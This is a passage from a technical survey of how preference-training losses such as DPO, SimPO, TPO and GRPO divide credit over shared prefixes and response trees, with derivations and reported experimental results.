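If the model used separate parameters for the two contexts, DPO would make these words more likely after "Multiplying" and less likely after "Adding". But the contexts are nearly the same, so both predictions depend on mostly the same parameters. Yuan and colleagues analysed an extreme case in which both responses share one set of logits at each later position. Suppose "sides" has a probability of 0.9 in the preferred response and 0.8 in the rejected one. The preferred response pushes the word's logit up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the rejected response pushes it down by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The net push is −0.1, so the word becomes less likely in both responses.

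One theorem covers two responses that differ in exactly one token. It assumes that the model gives each later token a higher probability in the preferred response than in the rejected one. One DPO step then leaves the probabilities of the shared prefix unchanged, raises that of the preferred token where the responses differ, and lowers those of all the identical tokens after it. The longer the identical ending, the more probability the preferred response loses. If the later tokens were more likely in the rejected response, the step would raise their probabilities instead.

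Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. In one dataset, the answers were single words, "Positive" or "Negative". In others, the same word began a phrase such as "Positive sentiment based on my judgement". The log-probability of the preferred answer rose in the single-word dataset and fell in the others, and it fell further when the phrase was longer.

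The direction of the change matches the theorem, but its size is harder to explain. Under Yuan and colleagues' first-order condition, the preferred answers with endings should still have become more likely, but they did not. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation may be too loose.

### How a shared prefix can still drift

A loss with no term for the prefix can still change its probability, because the model uses the same weights for the prefix and the continuations. Let $a$ be the gradient of the prefix's log-probability, and $b_w$ and $b_l$ the gradients for the two continuations. A DPO update moves the weights along $b_w - b_l$, so to first order the prefix changes by

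$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(u \mid x) \approx C\,\langle a,\; b_w - b_l \rangle$$

Here $C$ is positive and combines the learning rate with DPO's weight on the pair. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which measures how much two gradients point in the same direction. The change adds the same amount to the log-probability of both responses, so it can't affect their margin, but it can make both more likely or both less likely.

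Yuan and colleagues analyzed a simple case in which only the model's last layer learns, the responses differ only in their final token, and the model initially considers a fixed number of tokens equally likely at that point. The differing token raises the preferred response's log-probability by $C\lVert h \rVert^2$ and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, where $h$ is the model's internal representation at the branch point. If the drift is larger than $C\lVert h \rVert^2$, both responses move in the same direction. They argue that this is more likely with a long prefix, because $a$ is a sum over all the prefix's tokens.

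If we assume for simplicity that the representations at different positions point in broadly similar directions, the last-layer formula implies that a prefix token becomes more likely if it is the same word as the preferred token, and less likely if it is the same as the rejected one. Any other prefix token changes in proportion to the gap between the probabilities of those two words at its position, which is usually close to zero. Step A contains neither "Multiplying" nor "Adding", so the probabilities of its tokens should hardly change. But a full network shares many more weights than those in its last layer, so they may change more in practice.

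The GPT-2 experiment provides little evidence because only one of its datasets had a shared prefix, which was just "It has a". In ordinary training, other pairs may also change the prefix's probability more than this drift does. For example, a pair in which A is preferred to B directly pushes up A's probability.

### Losses that leave a push on the prefix

The cancellation depends on DPO giving both responses equal and opposite coefficients. For a general loss, Yuan and colleagues write the update as $d_w$ times the gradient of the preferred response minus $d_l$ times the gradient of the rejected one, so each shared prefix token has a coefficient of $d_w - d_l$.

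SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model, compares the average log-probability per token instead of the total. If the preferred response has $n_w$ tokens and the rejected one has $n_l$, the coefficient on each prefix token is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n_w} - \frac{1}{n_l}$$

If the preferred response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 200, SimPO gives each shared token a weight of +0.005, and swapping the lengths makes it −0.005. In the first case, the preferred response's tokens after the branch point get +0.01, and shared tokens are pushed up half as strongly only because the preferred response is shorter. If correct solutions tend to be shorter than wrong ones, SimPO would reinforce the openings they share, regardless of quality. Developers can avoid this with step-level training, which treats the prefix as part of the prompt and averages only over the continuations. Under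 SimPO, this gives a different loss from whole-response training.

Other methods add a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response. CPO and SLiC-HF apply this term throughout training, while DPO-Positive applies it only when the preferred response is less probable than under the reference model. The term covers every token in the preferred response, so it also raises the probability of the shared prefix. This is probably useful when the two responses diverge at the first mistake, because the prefix is then correct. But if the prefix contains a flawed step and the preferred response happens to reach the right answer anyway, the term makes the flawed step more probable.

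KTO gives each response its own term in the loss and doesn't need pairs. When a good and a bad response share a prefix, the good one pushes the prefix's probability up and the bad one pushes it down, but the two terms can have different weights, so their effects may not cancel.

| Loss | Coefficient left on each shared prefix token | Direct push on the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | None |
| IPO without averaging over tokens | 0 | None |
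| SimPO | Proportional to $1/n_w - 1/n_l$ | Up if the preferred response is shorter, down if it is longer |
| CPO, SLiC-HF | $\lambda$, the weight of the added term | Up |
| DPO-Positive | 0, or proportional to $\lambda$ when the added term is active | None or up |
| KTO | The difference between two separate weights | Up or down |

IPO uses a squared loss instead of DPO's logistic one. The shared prefix cancels in IPO's original form, but TRL, a widely used training library, averages the log-probabilities over tokens. As in SimPO, whether the prefix cancels then depends on the lengths of the responses.

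Changing the weights of individual tokens can have a similar effect. *GAW-PO* (2026) multiplies each rejected token's contribution by a number between 0 and 1 and leaves the preferred tokens unchanged, so a shared prefix need not cancel. Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each response's gradient by its own size, so that the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. This also stops the prefix from cancelling. They found that the rejected gradient was usually larger, so their method would usually raise the prefix's probability.

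### Do shared prefixes confuse DPO or shrink its margin?

The derivation doesn't support either of two arguments about why shared prefixes are a problem for DPO. Zhao and colleagues argue that shared prefixes can "confuse" DPO because DPO assumes a large gap in likelihood between the two responses. Liao and colleagues argue that shared steps reduce the margin, which makes it harder for the model to tell the responses apart.

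The margin measures how far the two responses' probabilities have moved from the reference model, so it doesn't depend on the gap between those probabilities. Every pair therefore starts with a margin of zero and the same weight, whether its responses share 200 tokens or none. During training, the shared prefix adds zero to the margin. Liao and colleagues' formula also gives zero for steps with the same text.

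A weaker version of the claim is true, however. One update increases the margin by an amount proportional to $\lVert b_w - b_l \rVert^2$, so the margin may grow slowly for a pair that differs only in one short step. This is because so little text differs, and two very short responses with no shared prefix would have the same problem. DPO partly compensates by giving more weight to pairs with low margins.

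*InfoPO* (2025) attributes a different problem to shared tokens, in which DPO makes the preferred response less likely. This explanation is plausible for shared tokens after the branch point, for the reasons Yuan and colleagues give, but it is wrong about DPO's direct effect on tokens before the branch point.

The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus the token's probability, so it never exceeds 1. *InfoPO* argues that the rejected response's gradient becomes extremely large as the response's probability approaches zero, because the formula divides by that probability, but the numerator shrinks as well.

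### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Researchers first connected this problem with near-identical pairs in early 2024. As Yuan and colleagues recount, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues observed in *Smaug* that DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses when the two responses in each pair differed by only a few edits. DPO-Positive was their solution. If the preferred response falls below its reference probability, the method subtracts a penalty from the margin:

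$$\lambda \max\!\big(0,\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big)$$

Otherwise the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. Yuan and colleagues later compared several losses on summaries of Reddit posts, using Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B. With DPO, both the preferred and rejected responses tended to become less likely. With DPO-Positive and other losses that add a likelihood term, the preferred responses consistently became more likely.

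*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named the problem likelihood displacement. It occurs when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls during training even though the loss is also falling. The paper calls it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as rewordings, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Their experiments show that displacement can happen even when the responses share no text. They trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time, using single-token answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of that exact "Yes" token fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability moved to other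 spellings such as "yes".

These results seem to contradict the +1 and −1 derivatives at the branch point. The derivatives are correct, but the model can't move its logits independently. It computes each logit as the inner product of an internal representation $h$ and a vector for that token, which can be written $W_k$ for token $k$. A DPO update moves $h$ along $W_w - W_l$, and this changes the logit of every token $k$ in proportion to

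$$\langle W_k,\; W_w - W_l \rangle$$

If "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, so the logit of "No" may barely rise. The logit of a third token whose vector is closer to this difference can rise more and lower the probability of "No". Razin and colleagues note that such vectors often encode meaning, which could explain why the opposite answer sometimes becomes more likely.

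For longer responses, they measure similarity by adding up the representations from which the model predicts each token. If these sums are $S_w$ and $S_l$, their score, called CHES, is

$$\langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

and a higher score predicts more displacement. Now suppose that the responses share a prefix. If $P$ is the sum of the representations in the shared context, and $Q_w$ and $Q_l$ are the sums after it, the score becomes $\langle P + Q_w,\; Q_l - Q_w \rangle$. As with drift, the prefix matters only through its overlap with the difference between the continuations.

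Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Leaving out the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop and worked better than adding a likelihood term to the loss. They recommend training on pairs whose two responses are sufficiently distinct.

Tree methods do nearly the opposite, since they look for siblings that differ as little as possible. Razin and colleagues' evidence comes from general instruction data and refusals, so it's unclear how far the recommendation applies to steps in mathematics. But mathematics isn't obviously safer, because *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that only a few responses to a math problem are correct, so probability that leaves a correct response may easily go to a wrong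 one. The same paper notes that researchers who blame similar pairs have measured similarity in different ways.

### What later work adds

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes displacement as DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero. It studies which alternatives to DPO's usual penalty for drifting from the reference model can prevent this.

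*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the lost probability to a few outlier tokens, so a response's probability can fall sharply even if most of its tokens barely change. Adding a regularisation term to DPO kept the likelihood of the preferred responses roughly constant throughout training.

*ACPO* (2026), which concerns models that handle images and text, reports that standard DPO reduced the implicit reward of preferred responses to about +2 and that of rejected ones to −25. The preferred responses had fallen from an earlier peak, but a reward of +2 means they were still more likely than under the reference model. If training started from the reference model, this is not displacement as Razin and colleagues define it, although *ACPO* describes it that way.

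*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also measures the probability of reworded versions of the preferred response. This helps to distinguish benign displacement from a general loss of probability across good answers. The same test on sibling pairs would show whether a correct step became less likely only because probability moved to other wordings of that step.

### TAB-PO and outputs that differ in a few tokens

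*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of responses that are almost identical throughout. The models read a text and output records in JSON, a structured data format. A correct and an incorrect output may differ in only one label, with the same brackets and field names before and after it.

In DPO, the gradients from the two responses cancel exactly on the tokens before the first difference. Fodeh and colleagues see this as a disadvantage because, if the model is unsure of a correct token in the shared prefix, DPO does nothing to make it more confident.

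After the first token where the two responses differ, identical brackets and field names follow different text, so their terms in the DPO loss no longer cancel. Fodeh and colleagues call this gradient dilution, because part of each update goes to tokens that don't affect whether the answer is correct. In their two datasets, the tokens that determine correctness average only 20.0% and 13.4% of the output.

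These shares probably overstate the problem. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that DPO multiplies every token's gradient by the same $\beta$, although the gradients can differ greatly. A closing bracket with a probability of 0.999 has a very small gradient, however many such brackets there are. But Fodeh and colleagues also measured the gradients, and found that a noticeable share of the updates in DPO and its variants went to formatting.

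They also describe preferred-token erosion, in which the margin grows even though an important correct token becomes less likely. Suppose an update lowers the log-probability of the correct label by 0.2, raises that of the rest of the preferred output by 0.1 in total, and lowers that of the rejected output by 0.5. Before scaling by $\beta$, the margin still rises by 0.4.

TAB-PO adds a penalty for correct tokens about which the model is unsure. If $G$ is the set of tokens in the preferred output whose current probability is below a threshold $\tau$, the added loss is

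$$\lambda\;\frac{1}{\max(1, |G|)} \sum_{t \in G} -\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

The main settings in the ablation tests were a threshold of $\tau = 0.87$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. With these settings, two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 give a penalty of about 0.23, and a token with a probability of 0.95 adds nothing because it is above the threshold. Because the sum covers the whole preferred output, the penalty also raises the probability of tokens below the threshold in the shared prefix, which DPO leaves alone.

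In every training pair, the preferred output is the correct one. Fodeh and colleagues made 60% of the rejected outputs by imitating mistakes that the model had made on validation data, such as confusing two labels or missing a record. They based the other 40% on ambiguities that experts had identified. They tested on PV-Miner, a private dataset of messages between patients and healthcare providers, and SciERC, a public dataset of scientific text.

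The table shows how much F1, a score that combines precision and recall, changed after preference training compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. Each value is the average of the published results for six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

| Task | DPO | DPO-Positive | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-Miner: main label | −0.6 | −0.3 | +4.5 |
| PV-Miner: detailed label | +0.4 | +0.8 | +6.2 |
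| PV-Miner: supporting passage | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| SciERC: relations between terms | +0.6 | +1.4 | +7.9 |
| SciERC: mentions of the same thing | +1.5 | +2.1 | +10.1 |
| SciERC: location of terms | +0.5 | +0.8 | +3.8 |

TAB-PO beat the best of six other preference methods in 39 of 42 comparisons. Its gains are largest on labels and links, where the score depends on a few tokens, as we would expect from Fodeh and colleagues' explanation.

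However, the added penalty is a form of supervised training on correct outputs. None of the six rival methods just continues that training on the same data, so some of the gain may come from the extra supervised training rather than from correcting DPO. Consistent with this possibility, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 80.5 on PV-Miner's main labels with the usual settings and 81.6 when $\lambda$ was four times as large.

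Another result fits neither explanation well. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.25, which leaves the penalty active on far fewer tokens, cut the same model's score to 61.6, well below the 74.8 it scored with plain DPO. If the penalty only limited the damage from DPO, weakening it should have brought the score back towards that of plain DPO. Differences in other settings might explain the gap, and running both methods with the same $\beta$ and learning rate would be a simple check.

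## How can preference training use the whole tree instead of single pairs?

A response tree usually contains many more pairs than a developer trains on. The rectangle tree has three pairs with a clear winner, since A1 beats each of the other responses. A developer can train on one of these pairs, on all of them, or on comparisons between unfinished steps, and each choice divides credit among the steps differently. In DPO, the prefix that two responses share cancels out of the loss, so a pair directly changes a step's probability only if exactly one of its responses passes through that step.

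### Counting the pushes

From the branch point onward, each pair pushes the probability of every step in the preferred response up once and that of every step in the rejected response down once. All pairs have the same weight at the start of training, so the net push on a step is the number of pairs in which it belongs to the preferred response minus the number in which it belongs to the rejected one.

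| Pairs used | Step A | Step B | A1's ending | A2's ending | B1's ending | B2's ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 over A2 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 over B1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| All three leaf pairs | +2 | −2 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Best and worst sibling at each level | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row uses the two sibling pairs from the search example, A over B and A1's ending over A2's. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also trains on sibling pairs, using only the best and worst candidate for each step.

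For rewards of 0 or 1, the pushes from a full set of leaf pairs have a simple form. Suppose a tree has $S$ successes and $F$ failures among its $N$ leaves, and $n$ of those leaves pass through a prefix $u$, with $s$ successes and $f$ failures. Leaves under $u$ win $s(F - f)$ comparisons against the rest of the tree and lose $f(S - s)$. The difference is

$$sF - fS = nN\,\big(\hat V(u) - \bar V\big)$$

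where $\hat V(u) = s/n$ is the estimated value of the prefix and $\bar V = S/N$ is the average reward of the whole tree. For step A this gives 2 × 4 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 2, as in the table. Training on every leaf pair therefore rewards a prefix for doing better than the tree's average, although nobody has labelled the prefix itself.

The model can't lower the probability of every option at a branch point, because the probabilities must add up to 1. If the two endings under B, both scored −1, were equally likely and the only ones possible, their effects would cancel exactly. If the model also gave some probability to endings that nobody sampled, those endings would become more likely.

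### Large subtrees and repeated evidence

The factor $n$ in the formula gives more weight to heavily sampled parts of the tree. Suppose a search completes step B eight times instead of twice, and every completion fails. B's estimated value is still 0, but its push grows from −2 to −8, and A's grows from +2 to +8. The only pair that separates A's good ending from its bad one, A1 over A2, is now one of nine pairs instead of one of three.

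A developer could correct this by dividing each pair's weight by the number of pairs that split at the same branch point. Step A would then get +1 and step B −1, no matter how many times the search completed B. But this correction treats eight failures the same as two, even though eight are stronger evidence against a step.

Using every pair also gives more weight to problems that the model solves about half the time. A tree with eight leaves gives 16 pairs if half its responses are correct, seven if only one is correct and none if they all fail. Li and colleagues limit this effect in *FastMCTS* by taking at most five pairs from each tree. They also blame a single step only if several completions from it have all failed. If the search has tried each branch only once, they compare the whole branches.

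Pairs from one tree aren't independent evidence. All three pairs in the rectangle tree depend on the reward for A1. If A1 had reached 24 through faulty reasoning, training on any of the three pairs would reinforce that reasoning, and step A would get its +2 because of one lucky answer. Sixteen pairs from an eight-leaf tree are still based on only eight checks. To test a trained model on unseen pairs, a developer should set aside whole problems, because a random split of the pairs would put the same responses in the training and test sets.

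When humans label the pairs, by contrast, each new comparison adds a new judgement. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) study how to spend a fixed labelling budget when generating responses is cheap. Their method generates a large pool of responses for each prompt and chooses the most informative pairs before anyone labels them. For DPO, they prove that this choice affects the final model through a single matrix, which measures how well the comparisons identify the parameter directions that matter for the final model's performance. Their method needed fewer labels than common selection rules in synthetic tests and in DPO experiments on film reviews and assistant conversations.

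Han and colleagues sampled their responses independently and didn't study trees. Comparing sibling responses that both start with A can't show whether A is better than B, so a good design for a tree would have to include some labeled pairs of responses that diverge at the first step.

### Does the choice of pairs change the final model?

Counting pushes describes only the start of training. As the margins grow, DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly, which can undo some of the initial imbalance. If verdicts are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, the expected loss on each pair is lowest when its margin equals the true difference in reward. A sufficiently flexible model can achieve this for all pairs at once, so the pairs' weights affect the speed of training but not the final margins, provided the comparisons connect the whole tree.

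An automatic checker doesn't produce such verdicts, because it always ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. The loss on each pair therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, without reaching a minimum. The final model depends on when training stops and how strongly each pair has influenced it by then, so for checked answers, choosing the pairs does mean choosing how to divide the credit.

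*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling can also change the outcome when the verdicts are noisy in a way that doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry model. It mainly analyses IPO, the variant of DPO with a squared loss. In IPO's best solution, a response's score is its average chance of beating an opponent drawn from the sampling distribution, and high-scoring responses gain log-probability in proportion to their scores.

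Suppose response X beats both Y and Z 60% of the time, and Y always beats Z. If all three are sampled equally often, and a response has an even chance against itself, X's average win rate is 0.57 and Y's is 0.63. IPO would favour Y, even though X beats it head to head. X has the higher average only if Z makes up less than a fifth of the samples. A large failed subtree could have the same effect as Z, because responses would score well for reliably beating its bad answers. Chen, He and colleagues prove that this reversal can't happen if preferences get stronger as two responses get further apart in the ranking, as they do under the Bradley–Terry model.

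### Tree Preference Optimization

Tree Preference Optimization (TPO), the method of Liao and colleagues, trains on a ranked list of responses from each tree. If response $i$ has a score $v_i$ between 0 and 1 and an implicit reward $\hat r_i$, the loss for one prompt is

$$-\sum_{v_i > v_j} \lambda_{ij} \log \sigma(\hat r_i - \hat r_j)$$

The sum covers every pair with different scores, and the weight on each is

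$$\lambda_{ij} = \big|2^{v_i} - 2^{v_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the response's current position when the model ranks the list by implicit reward. The weight comes from research on ranking documents, where the top few positions matter most. The position factor for a pair at ranks 1 and 2 is about 30 times the factor for a pair at ranks 9 and 10, so TPO puts little weight on the order of the worst responses.

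Graded scores also allow pairs in which both responses failed. Suppose a judge gives A1 a score of 1, A2 a score of 0.4 for its correct first step, and B1 and B2 a score of 0. A2 now beats both B responses, which adds two pairs. If all pairs have equal weight, the push on step A rises from +2 to +4. Liao and colleagues think A2 loses this credit under a binary label.

But the two new pairs also change the push on A2's wrong ending from −1 to +1, because they reward everything in A2 after the prompt, including "Adding the sides gives 10". A1's correct ending still gets a larger push, +3. Whether the wrong ending becomes more likely depends on its starting probability. In the simple case where the model can adjust each option separately, the wrong ending's logit rises if its probability is below one quarter and falls if it is above. Comparing A with B directly, as unfinished steps, would credit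 the sound step without rewarding the wrong ending.

### The weight on similar steps

TPO's other component, the adaptive step reward, changes how much each step contributes to the margin. It matches the steps of two responses by position and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If $c_k$ is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings at step $k$ and $m_k$ is that step's ordinary DPO margin, the new margin is

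$$\sum_k (1 + c_k)\, m_k$$

Liao and colleagues introduce this weight to help the model focus on the steps where two responses differ, and to compensate for the margin they believe is lost to shared steps. An identical shared step gets the largest possible weight, 2, but its margin is still zero, as they note.

Among steps that differ, the weight is higher for pairs that are more alike. A pair of steps with a similarity of 0.9 gets a weight of 1.9, and a pair with a similarity of 0.2 gets 1.2. This seems to be the opposite of concentrating on distinctive steps. It could still help when two steps differ only in one wrong number, since that number may be the whole reason for the preference. But two correct steps with different wording would also get a high weight, and the model has little to learn from preferring one over the other.

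Liao and colleagues give an example with three responses to a problem about adding complex numbers. Responses 1 and 2 are both correct but worded differently, while response 3 is worded like response 1 but gets the order of operations wrong. They want the model to treat 1 and 2 as close and 3 as far away. But if the embeddings capture meaning, the formula gives the larger weight to the comparison between 1 and 2, which initially pushes those two apart faster.

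They nevertheless report that the adaptive reward left a smaller margin between responses 1 and 2 than between 1 and 3. This may be because a heavily weighted margin reaches a given size after a smaller change in the model, so the updates shrink sooner. Two examples are too few to settle this. Weighting steps by $1 - c_k$, which favours dissimilar steps, would test the stated aim more directly.

### How much TPO gains from using more pairs

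Liao and colleagues started from the 10,795 problems in the Step-DPO dataset, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. Qwen2-7B-Instruct generated eight more solutions to each problem by continuing from intermediate steps of the correct one. ChatGPT then scored all ten solutions from −100 to 100, with the correct solution as a reference.

The average score was 54, so the trees contained many good solutions. Liao and colleagues explain that once a prefix contains the key steps, the rest is easy to complete. Any opening steps that all ten solutions share get no direct training signal, because the two solutions in every pair diverge only after those steps.

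The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. The DPO column uses one pair per problem.

| Starting model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 24.8 | 27.4 | 28.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 45.2 | 50.0 | 50.9 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | 69.5 | 70.3 | 71.9 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.8 | 56.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 |
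| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.8 | 41.7 | 49.2 | 51.8 |

TPO beats DPO by 1.4 to 4.2 points, but it also trains on far more comparisons. For two of the models, Liao and colleagues tested versions of DPO that use more of the ten ranked responses. One pairs the best response with each of the other nine, and another pairs each response with the next one in the ranking.

| Training | Qwen2-7B | DeepSeekMath-7B |
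|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 50.9 | 71.9 |
| DPO, neighbouring responses | 51.6 | 72.1 |
| DPO, best against each other response | 53.3 | 72.7 |
| TPO without the adaptive step reward | 54.0 | 73.1 |
| Full TPO | 54.4 | 73.4 |

Ordinary DPO that pairs the best response with each of the others achieves about two thirds of TPO's gain over the one-pair baseline on Qwen2-7B, and about half on DeepSeekMath. Some of that improvement may come from more training on each problem, since the one-pair baseline used only two of the ten responses.

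Neighbouring pairs may have done so little because most of their pushes cancel. In a strict ranking, every response except the first and last wins one comparison and loses one, so at the start of training it gets one push up and an equal push down. The nine pairs then have the same net effect as a single pair of the best and worst responses. Pairing the best response with each of the other nine instead gives it nine pushes up and each of the others one push down.

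The adaptive step reward adds 0.4 points for Qwen2-7B and 0.3 for DeepSeekMath. Liao and colleagues trained each model 20 times with the reward and 20 times without, and found a statistically significant difference on all four test sets. The effect is therefore probably real in this set-up, but small. A uniform increase in the weights is unlikely to explain the gain, because that would act like a larger $\beta$, and TPO did better with a smaller $\beta$.

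They also suggest that the rank weights stop preferred responses from becoming less likely. The loss doesn't guarantee this because, like the DPO loss, it depends only on differences between implicit rewards.

Outside mathematics, the results were mixed. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, Qwen2-7B's score rose from 62.4% to 65.6% with DPO and 69.6% with TPO. On HumanEval, a programming test, its score fell from 75.0% to 68.3% with DPO and 65.9% with TPO. Liao and colleagues attribute the fall to forgetting and warn that TPO may make forgetting worse.

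### Comparing strategies before executions

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (CU-DPO) divides the comparisons into two phases, one for choosing an approach and one for carrying it out. The model answers each of 450 mathematics problems with eight prompt templates, such as working backwards, checking each step or using numerical methods. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scores each answer between 0 and 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence.

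In the first phase, the best answer to each problem is preferred to each of the other seven, which gives 3,150 pairs. The second phase is meant to compare answers that use the same strategy, so the model rewrites answers that score below 0.4 for up to five rounds, fixing mistakes but keeping the strategy.

All 28 pairs for each problem agree with a single ranking, so the paper overstates the problem when it argues that using them all would give conflicting signals. Its reason is that only a quarter of the pairs include the best strategy. Using all the pairs does push up the second-best strategy, which is wasteful if the model only needs to find the best one. If a strategy gets +1 for each pair in which it is preferred and −1 for each pair in which it is rejected, the eight strategies total +7, +5, +3, +1, −1, −3, −5 and −7 from best to worst. With only the pairs that include the best strategy,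 it gets +7 and the others get −1 each.

The strategies in CU-DPO come from instructions in the prompt, and answers that use the same strategy need not share any opening text. CU-DPO therefore applies the idea of a tree, but its responses do not form a tree in the strict sense. Unlike training on a sibling pair, training on a within-strategy pair can directly change how an answer begins.

The table gives accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on three sets of 150 held-out problems.

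| Training | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 64.2 | 42.1 | 38.5 |
| Whole-response DPO | 65.3 | 43.2 | 39.4 |
| Step-DPO | 66.8 | 44.3 | 40.1 |
| CU-DPO | 69.8 | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| CU-DPO, then Step-DPO | 71.9 | 51.2 | 46.3 |

CU-DPO also beat Step-DPO on all three sets with six other models. The breakdown of its gains suggests that choosing the right strategy is not the main bottleneck, contrary to the paper's conclusion. On DeepMath, the strategy phase raised accuracy from 64.2% to 66.1%, slightly less than Step-DPO achieved, and the second phase then added 3.7 points. The second phase also included training on repaired answers, so better examples may explain part of its gain.

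The data don't separate strategy from execution cleanly, either. The first phase has only one original answer per strategy, so a good strategy can lose because of one careless mistake. With several answers per strategy, the results could be averaged, as with a prefix value. In the second phase, 1,989 of the 2,680 pairs compare two original answers. Each problem has only one original answer per strategy, so these pairs must compare different strategies, which this phase avoids according to the main text. The results support the whole procedure but don't show that the separation caused the improvement.

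### Which pairs to leave out or weight down

DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the model orders it, regardless of how much better the preferred response is. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) illustrates this with two pairs from outside language modelling. In the first, the rewards differ by 10, and the model assigns the correct ordering a probability of about 50%. In the second, the rewards differ by only 0.01, but the model strongly favours the worse solution and assigns the correct ordering about 8%. The second pair therefore gets nearly twice the weight of the first. A search tree can produce many pairs with such small differences, since siblings often have almost equal values.

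A minimum score gap removes most of them. *CodeSteer* (2025), which trains a model to guide another model in solving problems with code or text, keeps two pieces of guidance from the same parent as a pair only if their scores differ by more than 2. It also requires at least one score to be positive. Without this second rule, guidance scoring −2 would be preferred to guidance scoring −5, and the model could learn to give a wrong answer quickly.

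This rule conflicts with TPO's use of graded failures. A2 contains a sound step that B2 lacks, but *CodeSteer*'s rule would discard the pair if both had negative scores. Which approach is better probably depends on why one failure scores higher than another. If the score reflects correct reasoning, the comparison is useful, but if it mainly rewards short or well-presented answers, training on it could teach the model to write wrong answers that are only shorter or better presented.

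A very large gap in score between the preferred and rejected responses isn't ideal either. Liao and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B with DPO on rejected responses from four score ranges, and the responses with moderate scores gave the best results. They suggest that the model learns little from very bad responses because they are too unlike the preferred one, and that very good ones are too hard to tell apart from it.

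Other methods change the emphasis on pairs instead of discarding them. Xie and colleagues use visit counts to soften doubtful labels, and *Towards Self-Improvement of LLMs via MCTS* (2024) combines pairs from search trees with a curriculum that changes the emphasis during training. *GPO*, which concentrates on critical steps, reports scores 1.1 to 6.7 points higher than plain DPO in all seven of its comparisons. *Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (2025) builds preference trees from debates between models, so that a student model learns from the intermediate arguments as well as the final answers.

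For agents that use websites, *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends pairing actions at the step where two attempts differ. A checker passes or fails each action, and the method looks for attempts that reached the same page with the same goal. If one attempt sets a priority field to "High", as the goal requires, and another sets it to "Low", those two actions form a pair. The attempts may have reached the page by different routes, but the training prompt contains only the page and the goal, so training on the pair neither rewards nor penalizes the earlier actions.

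## How does reinforcement learning divide credit over the same trees?

Reinforcement learning can use the rewards at the leaves directly, without turning them into pairs. A common method for language models is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, a checker gives each one a reward, and response $i$ gets the advantage

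$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\mathrm{std}(r)$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. Training raises the log-probability of a response's tokens in proportion to the response's advantage, or lowers it if the advantage is negative. Every token in the response gets the same advantage.

### The credit that a shared step receives

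In the rectangle tree, the average reward is 0.25. Before division by the standard deviation, A1 has an advantage of +0.75 and the other three responses have −0.25. Step A appears in both A1 and A2, so its tokens get +0.75 from A1 and −0.25 from A2, an average of +0.25. This equals the value of A minus the value of the root, 0.5 − 0.25. Step B averages −0.25 in the same way.

GRPO therefore credits a shared prefix with the average outcome of the responses that contain it, even though its formula has no term for prefixes. This weakens the objection that GRPO treats all tokens of a response equally. Training on the failed response A2 makes its sound first step less likely, but training on A1 raises the likelihood of the same step by more. If four independent responses had no text in common, each step would appear only once, and the same averaging would happen only over many batches.

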